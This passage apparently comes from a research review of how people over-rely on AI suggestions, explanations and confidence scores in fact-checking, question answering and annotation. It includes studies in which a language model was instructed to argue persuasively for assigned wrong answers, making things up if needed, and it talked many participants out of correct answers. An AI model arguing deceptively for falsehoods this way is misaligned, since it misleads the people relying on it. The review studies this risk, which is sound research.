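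Many users assume that a language model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues listened to 16 people thinking aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Four of them thought so because of the step-by-step working it gave for problems such as maths questions. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

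Some models write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. This reasoning is not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer, though it may seem more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards. Sun treats it as another kind of explanation that researchers have to test, and devotes part of the thesis to whether the existing tests of its faithfulness are reliable. Chain-of-thought text can also be long and full of false starts, so people may react to it differently than they do to the short, finished justifications used in most experiments.

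*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports that professional fact-checkers need explanations that trace the model's reasoning path, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. A written justification can cite evidence that readers can check, but they have to take its account of the model's reasoning on faith. This matters most when an annotator uses the explanation to judge the model. If she uses it only to judge the item, an unfaithful explanation can still help her, as Fok and Weld argue, provided it lets her confirm the answer.

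### Help with checking facts

Si and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia paragraphs as aids for checking facts. Eighty people, 16 in each of five conditions, judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims were hard because people had written them to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, or ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

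People working from the claim alone were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation, and the explanation was much quicker to use, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Judged by these totals, the explanations were a clear success. The results look different when divided by whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
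|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia paragraphs** | 79% | 54% |
| **ChatGPT's verdict and explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **ChatGPT's explanations for both answers** | 73% | 56% |
| **Paragraphs, verdict and explanation** | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they seldom sensed a problem. Many commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so accepted what ChatGPT had written.

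No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 35% measures their combined effect. Jain and colleagues' later fact-checking experiment included a group that saw only the verdict, and its results suggest that written explanations add to the harm. The groups of 16 are small, so the individual percentages could easily be off by several points.

Showing explanations for both answers removed the harm but also much of the benefit. People then had to decide which argument was better, and about 42% of their comments described doing this. It was difficult because ChatGPT could write a good argument for the wrong side. At the rates in the table, people would have been right on about 69% of all the claims, less than with a single explanation. Copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have been more accurate than either.

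### More words, more confidence

Readers could reject wrong answers more easily if the explanations for them sounded less certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' explanations differ in this way. They used three models, now several generations old, that answered between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions correctly. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the probability that the model had assigned to the answer.

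The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

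In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the phrase each began with, such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave no reasons and had about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons).

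The phrases about certainty also strongly affected people's confidence, so the researchers examined what happened when the phrases matched the model's own probability. They kept only the responses that paired "I am not sure" with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

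Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects and gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them. Participants who recognised a doubtful answer still had to find a better one among the remaining options. An annotator choosing between two labels has an easier task, since rejecting the wrong label leaves only the right one.

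### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of an explanation from those of the sources that often accompany it. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants read a response from "Theta", an imaginary language model that was right half the time. Every response gave an answer, and the researchers varied whether it also included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

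| What Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| **Answer and explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| **Answer and sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| **Answer, explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on the two kinds of response. All the figures are low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants also agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, because the wrong answer to these questions usually sounds more likely.

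When responses included no sources, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation scored 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so readers apparently found the arguments for false answers just as good. Explanations also made participants less curious to know more. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only an answer, and 27.6% of the time if it gave an explanation too.

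Sources on their own had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong but provided sources, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they had not. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. The links were also all real and the linked pages mostly accurate, which one can't assume of every system. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false information from AI, suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

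It doesn't follow that designers should leave explanations out. Adding one to a response that already had sources increased accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and reduced it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a model that was right a proportion *a* of the time, the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever

6.5 × a > 8.7 × (1 − a)

which is true if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right on 80% of items, people would get more answers right with the explanation and would also copy more of the model's errors.

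Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so this comparison is between different questions, and the three with contradictions may have been easier. But several participants described noticing the problem with the Brazilian figures. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong.

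Comments from Si and colleagues' participants support this. When participants rejected a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, their most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and that his body was taken to New York for burial. ChatGPT called this false, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant pointed out that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Highlighting words can't expose an error this way, because it adds no statements that could contradict the verdict.

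The protection is only partial, since about seven in ten people still accepted Theta's self-contradictory answers. It would also be weaker with a model that made as many mistakes but contradicted itself less often, because readers would have fewer chances to catch the mistakes.

### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier than it was with Theta's links by placing two documents on the same screen as a language model's verdict on a claim. Participants could open the documents with a click. In trial sessions, when asked to decide whether the claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question for the main experiment. In that experiment, 208 people each saw eight verdicts, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more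 research.

One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, for instance because one document contradicted the claim. A third group got only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty, which the other groups also saw. The kind of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used the verdict:

| What the text explained | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
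|---|---|---|
| **The verdict** | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| **The model's uncertainty** | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| **Nothing** | 72.8% | 35.5% |

This result is much better than those of the experiments with ChatGPT and Theta, because people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones and the explanations did not clearly increase overreliance. Easy access to the documents is a likely reason, since 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. But every group had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much difference they made. Participants could also avoid committing to an answer by choosing "Do more research", an option that an annotator who has to choose between "positive" and "negative" doesn't have.

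The explanations seemed to replace some of the reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Those who skipped some may have felt that the explanation told them enough, which is convenient but risky if it summarises the documents incorrectly.

After the task, participants rated their trust in the system. Those who reported more trust tended to have based more of their decisions on the explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer on the documents (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and the cause could run either way. Someone who distrusts a system has a reason to check the documents, and someone who checks them may find mistakes and lose trust. One participant described checking out of distrust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

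People who trusted the system more also relied on its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43). The paper then reports a negative correlation between trust and reliance within each of the three groups. That can hardly be right, because the groups did not differ clearly in either trust or reliance, so three negative correlations would produce a negative one overall. The negative figures may belong to a different comparison.

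Explanations helped some participants find errors. Several distrusted a verdict when the logic in its explanation was faulty, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others compared the explanation with the documents and became suspicious if it left out something important. These comments don't show how often people caught errors this way, but they describe what advocates of explanation hope for. Participants had mixed opinions of the uncertainty explanations, and one found some of them contradictory and confusing.

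### Advisers that keep being wrong

An annotator works with the same model for hundreds of items, so she might learn to discount its arguments if it kept misleading her. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, even if it had to make things up. After each conversation, participants could change their answer.

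The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all of them, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often the language model won people over in that final conversation:

| Experiment | Had been right four times | Had been right twice | Had been wrong four times |
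|---|---|---|---|
| **1: people learned the correct answers** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2: people did not learn them** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3: people learned the correct answers** | 67% | | 21% |
| **3: people did not learn them** | 38% | | 48% |
| **4: people learned the correct answers** | 90% | 55% | |

People relied less on an adviser that had misled them when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. That experiment is the most demanding test because the last conversation was about the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, an adviser that was wrong in all five conversations still persuaded nearly half of the participants to abandon a correct answer they had been about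 95% sure of.

Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found that people respond to errors they can see. In the study, 577 people saw ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were failures. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on another diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. A false argument about physics is harder to spot than a failed diagram, which anyone can check against the sketch.

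Participants in the second experiment had some sense when the advice was wrong. They rated how often the adviser said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.0 to the adviser that was always wrong and 3.0 to the one that was always right. But both advisers persuaded them equally often, so judging by a questionnaire alone would have overstated their caution.

Right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones in some conditions. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among people who received no feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when its answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. Other participants got a one-line hint that named an answer without an argument. They adopted it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so the advantage disappeared. Discussion evidently gave people some chance to find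 weaknesses in a wrong answer.

The advantage also depended on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, they estimate that a language model would persuade 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right to change their answer. At 90% confidence, the estimates are 77% and 60%. People who were right were therefore harder to persuade only if they were fairly confident, and even then a majority would give up the right answer. In annotation, people would be most likely to be talked out of a right answer on ambiguous items, where they most want help.

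True answers had an advantage partly because the model sometimes stopped defending false ones. In one question, a sourdough starter doubled in size every day for ten days, and participants had to say when it had reached half its final size. The correct answer is day nine. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, abandoned the false answer of day five in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend it. The fourth experiment used the newer GPT-5 and left this question out. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had abandoned its assigned answer in 4.6% of the conversations where that answer was false, while GPT-5 never did so.

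## Which people are most easily swayed

When two annotators see the same wrong label with the same three highlighted words, one may accept it and the other reject it. A project manager who knew in advance which annotators were likely to copy a model's errors could show them less information or check their labels more often. Schmidt and Biessmann looked for a way to predict this from a gambling task that the 248 workers in their 2020 experiment completed before labelling film reviews.

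### The gambling task

In each round, a worker chose between a guaranteed $0.25 and a gamble that could pay $0.25, $0.40, $1.00, $2.50 or $6.25. In half the rounds, the screen showed the chance of winning, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. Psychologists call this kind of uncertainty risk. In the other rounds, the screen hid 24%, 50% or 74% of the information about the odds, which made the gamble ambiguous. The real chance of winning an ambiguous gamble was always 50%, but workers could not see that.

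Schmidt and Biessmann described the choices with a formula from earlier research on decisions:

subjective value = (p − βA/2) × v^α

Here p is the chance of winning, A is the share of the odds that the screen hides, and v is the prize in dollars. The person's attitude to risk is α, and her attitude to ambiguity is β.

Suppose the choice is between a certain $0.25 and a 25% chance of $1.00, with nothing hidden. Both options are worth 25 cents on average, so the choice depends on α:

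| | Value of the certain $0.25 | Value of the gamble | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.25 | Certain money |
| **α = 1** | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| **α = 1.5** | 0.125 | 0.25 | Gamble |

If the chance of winning is 50% but the screen hides half of the odds, someone with a β of 0.8 values the gamble as if the chance were 30% (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 2), while someone with a β of −0.4 values it as if the chance were 60%.

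People do not always choose the option they value more, so the model includes a third personal number, γ, for how closely choices follow values:

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × (value of certain money − value of gamble)))

With an α of 0.5 and a γ of 4, a worker would take the gamble in the table about 27% of the time. The researchers fitted the three numbers to each worker's choices, and the fitted model predicted 83.5% of all choices correctly. Some choices were easy to predict because about a fifth of the gambles paid no more than the certain $0.25.

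Workers with an α above 1 counted as risk tolerant and those with a β below 0 as ambiguity tolerant, which produced four groups:

| | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk averse** | 103 | 45 |
| **Risk tolerant** | 21 | 79 |

### Whether risk-averse people copy more

Risk-averse workers moved most towards the model's labels (p < 0.001), especially when they saw the label and highlights without a confidence score. Their accuracy also fell, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as a sign of blind trust. Risk-tolerant workers moved less (p = 0.003). Tolerance of ambiguity had no significant effect.

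Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that susceptibility to algorithmic bias depends significantly on a person's attitude to risk. But both risk groups shifted significantly, and the conclusion requires a test of whether one shifted more than the other, which they do not appear to report. From their wording, p = 0.003 could possibly be that test, but it most likely compares different screens within one group, as the figure for risk-averse workers does.

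The two p-values cannot replace the missing test, partly because the groups differed in size, with 148 risk-averse workers and 100 risk-tolerant ones. If a shift gives p = 0.003 in 100 people, a shift of the same size would give roughly p = 0.0003 in 148. The published p-values are therefore compatible with risk attitude making no difference. A difference between two shifts is also harder to detect than a single shift. An experiment with just enough people to detect a screen's average effect would need about four times as many to detect a difference of that size between the screen's effects on two equally large groups.

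The two attitudes also overlapped. About 70% of the risk-averse workers were averse to ambiguity too, compared with 21% of the risk-tolerant ones, so comparing workers by risk attitude partly compares them by ambiguity attitude. Separating the two attitudes depends on the smaller groups in the table. The 21 workers who tolerated risk but not ambiguity seemed to respond in the opposite way to those who were averse to both, but there were only about seven of them for each of the three versions of the screen. Schmidt and Biessmann acknowledge that some groups were too small to reveal an effect. This also weakens their suggestion that ambiguity tolerance matters less with AI than it does between people.

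Risk aversion could make people copy a model more often, if agreeing with it feels safer than overruling it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but so far it comes from one set of 50 reviews.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

Psychologists use "need for cognition" to mean how much someone enjoys demanding thought. We might expect people who score high on it to check a model's answers and copy fewer of its errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used designs meant to make them think before accepting it.

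The researchers divided participants at the median score on a four-question test of need for cognition. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, they responded as follows:

| | Copied the AI | Chose the right ingredient | Chose another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High scorers, plain explanation** | 77% | 8% | 16% |
| **High scorers, designs that prompt thought** | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| **Low scorers, plain explanation** | 50% | 9% | 38% |
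| **Low scorers, designs that prompt thought** | 37% | 26% | 39% |

With plain explanations, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking copied far more of the AI's errors than low scorers did. But low scorers gained nothing by copying less, because they mostly replaced the AI's wrong ingredient with another wrong one. Each list had about ten ingredients, so rejecting a wrong suggestion didn't leave only the right answer, as it would for annotators with two labels. High scorers were also better at the task overall, choosing the right ingredient 67% of the time compared with 44% for low scorers. The paper doesn't report separate results for the two groups working without the AI, so it can't show which group the suggestions influenced more.

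Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that prompt thought mainly help people who already enjoy thinking, and so might widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. When they tested each group separately, copying fell significantly among high scorers (by 20 percentage points) but not among low scorers (by 13 points), though the two reductions are similar. The share of right ingredients rose significantly in both groups, by 21 and 17 points.

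Other studies disagree about whether need for cognition matters. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion by their advisers, and *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that such people benefited more from explanations in two studies with 264 and 210 participants. But in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge loan applications and found no detectable difference between people with high and low need for cognition in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how demanding they found the task (p = 0.47). In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition did not predict how often people chose to use AI (p = 0.50), although a favourable attitude to AI did.

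*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2023) tested whether personality predicts who copies an AI's errors. Participants followed a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, with help from an AI. Neither need for cognition nor any of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as neuroticism and agreeableness, significantly predicted overreliance. However, the paper gives a correlation of −0.31 between need for cognition and overreliance, with p = 0.10, and a correlation that large among nearly 140 people would be clearly significant. One of the two numbers must be wrong or mislabelled, so the result is weak evidence either way.

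### Knowing about AI

Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller (2025), in *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot*, asked people to decide on promotions as personnel managers, with advice from a biased or an unbiased algorithm. Participants with higher AI literacy relied less on the biased advice. Those with a strong "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself, relied on it more, which the researchers had not expected. This was a pilot experiment, so both results need confirmation in a larger one.

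Whether people with higher AI literacy seem easier or harder to sway may depend a good deal on how researchers measure literacy. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on an AI assistant, even though they rated its competence lower. The paper notes that earlier research with objective tests found the reverse, that less literate people were more receptive to AI, and suggests that self-ratings may partly reflect confidence. A manager who tried to identify careful annotators by asking how well they understood AI might therefore choose the wrong people.

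Knowing AI's weaknesses may do more to limit reliance on it than general familiarity does, but the known effects are small. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports slightly less reliance among people who were more aware of AI's limitations. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), frequent users of generative AI relied on its advice a little more, with a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. People's beliefs about what AI can do helped predict how often they asked for advice, but not how much they relied on it.

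### Forgetting how common things are

People often give too little weight to how common something is when they judge a particular case, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. Someone in Europe with a fever and aching joints probably has influenza rather than dengue, even if the symptoms fit both. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an AI makes a similar mistake. They told 46 people that colds were very common, influenza common and dengue very rare, then asked them to diagnose imaginary patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. Each person worked with two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases.

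Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the other model increased them by about 58%. People who worked with the other model also began to choose dengue more often before they saw its advice on a case, much like the students who kept making an AI's errors after it was removed.

Yet when their first answer was wrong and the dengue-heavy model's advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Many may have started ignoring its advice after noticing that it kept suggesting dengue.

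The experiment shows that a lopsided model can shift people's diagnoses, but not that people prone to base-rate neglect are easier to sway. The researchers inferred neglect from how often the whole group chose each disease, without scoring individuals. To test that, they would need to measure each person's use of base rates beforehand and then compare how much the same advice changed their diagnoses.

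### Skilled people

A skilled annotator can gain less accuracy from a model and lose more. If the model is right 80% of the time, someone who scores 70% alone would gain ten points by copying it, and someone who scores 90% would lose ten. The more accurate annotator in Fort and Sagot's study got worse when correcting a weak program's labels. Skill at a task should help people notice wrong suggestions, but it may also make them too sure of their own answers.

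Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* with 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking a correct AI answer when there was one.

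A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams rejected too much good advice and some weak teams accepted too much bad advice, while teams of middling ability balanced the two errors best. Skill may therefore affect which mistake people make more than how many they make. But with only nine teams, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out a link between the two skills.

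Underreliance was more common than overreliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and they switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Those cases include ones where the AI was also right, so the 1.7% understates how often teams accepted wrong advice when they received it. Both rates are low enough that the difference between them comes from a few dozen decisions at most.

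An AI's agreement could mislead even these players. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were especially prone to this.

On another type of question, an AI that the team had not muted could answer before the team saw its answer. The players more often trusted the AI too much on these questions, and 73% of their decisions to mute an AI came later than would have been ideal with perfect foresight. So the same experts could be too cautious about answers they could inspect and too trusting of a system acting on its own.

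### Whether to tailor transparency to the person

Schmidt and Biessmann suggest measuring people's attitudes to risk and setting the level of transparency accordingly. The evidence does not yet justify this. Even if risk-averse people copy more of the model's errors, a manager would need to know that changing the level of transparency improves their labels, and improves them more than other people's. Hiding the model's label would also deprive them of its correct suggestions. Researchers could test the proposal directly by choosing the level of transparency for some annotators according to their risk attitude and for others at random, then comparing the accuracy of their labels on new reviews.

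People's earlier behaviour is a more promising guide to overreliance than their personality. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, participants who copied more of the AI's wrong or second-best prescriptions in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten. This doesn't prove that overreliance is a lasting trait, because people may have settled on a strategy for the session. Overreliance also depends on time pressure. Among people who saw the AI's advice before answering, adding a timer raised it from 41% to 59%, so a manager who looks for overreliers during a rushed batch might be seeing the effect of the deadline.

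Swaroop and colleagues then explored whether the two kinds of people needed different help. On hard questions with a timer, those who copied the advice more scored 55% when they saw it at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way, and answered faster when they saw the advice at once. The researchers found this pattern by dividing up data they had already collected, and they did not test a system that adapted to each person as they worked. An annotation project could look for the same difference by mixing in items whose correct labels it already knows, including some that the model gets wrong.

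## How much to show an annotator, and when

Even if a project manager can't predict which annotators will copy a model's errors, she can change what all of them see. She can delay the model's label, hide it on some items, or replace it with something else, such as the evidence the model found. Researchers have tried several of these designs. Most prevent some copied errors, but they either slow people down or lead them to reject correct suggestions they would otherwise have accepted.

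### Answering before the suggestion appears

*To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with pictures of meals, tested three designs meant to prompt thought. Some participants chose an ingredient themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. A third group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers found no clear differences between these designs, so they pooled the results and compared them with those of people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and of people who worked without AI.

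| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Copied the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42% | 49% | |
| **Suggestion shown at once** | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| **Designs that prompt thought** | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With these designs, people copied a quarter fewer of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. It rose by about one, which implies that the designs also made people reject some good suggestions, and that they chose the right ingredient roughly five points less often when the AI was right. The designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people had lost on the AI's mistakes.

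The added time depends on the design. A 30-second wait per review would add 25 minutes to a batch of 50 film reviews, which the unassisted workers in Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 experiment would have labelled in under eight minutes. Having annotators answer before they see any assistance adds much less time when there are only two labels, because they have to read the review anyway and need at most one more click. It also records the initial answers needed for some of the measures of reliance described earlier.

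Participants found the thought-prompting designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a manager who chooses the screen annotators prefer might well get the one that leads them to copy the AI's answers most.

### Withholding the label

A designer might hide the model's label whenever the model is uncertain, so that annotators can't copy it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposed a related system that advises people only when the advice is likely to help them. Hiding some labels could also change how annotators treat the ones they see.

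*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this second effect with 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. Some received AI advice every time. The researchers told the others that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and these participants saw only "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

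| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their own financial skill highly** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice had clearly different effects on the two groups (p = 0.016), although the fall among the less confident people could have been due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, withholding seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among those who always received advice, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, among those who sometimes received none.

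Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced mental effort, because self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But they estimate that this reduction accounts for only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance.

The experiment did not test whether hiding uncertain labels improves decisions. The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, and all the advice they gave was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With a real model, a more receptive annotator would also accept more of the wrong labels still shown. If she knows that uncertain labels are hidden, a missing label also works as a crude confidence score.

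### A confidence score without reasons

The experiment mentioned earlier from Zhang and colleagues' *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) shows how a confidence score can affect people by itself. From eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, 72 Mechanical Turk workers guessed whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they made their own prediction for each of 40 more, then chose between it and the model's. Half of the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

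Workers who did not see the model's confidence score chose its prediction about equally often whether the score was high or low. Those who saw the score chose the prediction more often when the score was above 80%. This is the change designers would want, but the workers' final predictions were no more accurate.

The model was right in 75% of cases, and the workers on their own in 65%. The workers were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so keeping their own answer when its confidence score was low did not help. When the score was high, they seldom disagreed with the model anyway.

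Half of the workers had to decide whether to leave a case to the model without seeing its prediction, and the score influenced them much as it did the others. A project could show annotators the score but hide the model's label, so that they could hand over items without the label affecting their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues also tested a chart explaining how much each fact counted towards the prediction. They found no benefit, but only nine people saw the chart.

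### Telling people what the model takes into account

Zhang and colleagues told some workers, who knew people's marital status, that their version of the model had been trained without it. This made no difference to how often those workers chose the model's predictions. Marital status probably added little to the model's accuracy, which was 83% on its test data without it and 84% with it.

Results were better in the forecasting experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. By default, participants tended towards "naïve advice weighting", blending their own forecast with the algorithm's instead of considering what information they had that the algorithm lacked. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

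Suppose an algorithm uses past sales to forecast that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager knows about a planned promotion that should add 50, so the best forecast is 150. If her own rough guess is 120 and she averages it with the algorithm's forecast, she will predict 110. She will also move away from the algorithm's forecast for products she knows nothing extra about, when she should have kept it.

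Telling participants which information the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when they could not see how the algorithm combined it. In another experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information, and error fell by 34%.

The equivalent for film reviews would be a note saying that the model counts words and ignores their order. An annotator would then have a reason to overrule the model when she reads "neither funny nor charming", and less reason to do so elsewhere. The note would take almost no effort to provide, because it is the same for every review. However, a forecaster can adjust a number by degrees, while an annotator can only accept or reject a label, so the gain may not carry over to annotation. The gain would probably also be smaller with a language model that reads the same text as the annotator,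 unless she knows something about the subject or the project's rules that the model doesn't.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues could show raters any part of their fact-checking model's work. The model searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group of raters worked alone and nine others saw different parts of this output. Some of these displays, as described earlier, led people to copy errors. One that did not showed the search results and the selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict. On the 280 sentences about which the model was least confident, the results were:

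| What raters saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the model** | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% |
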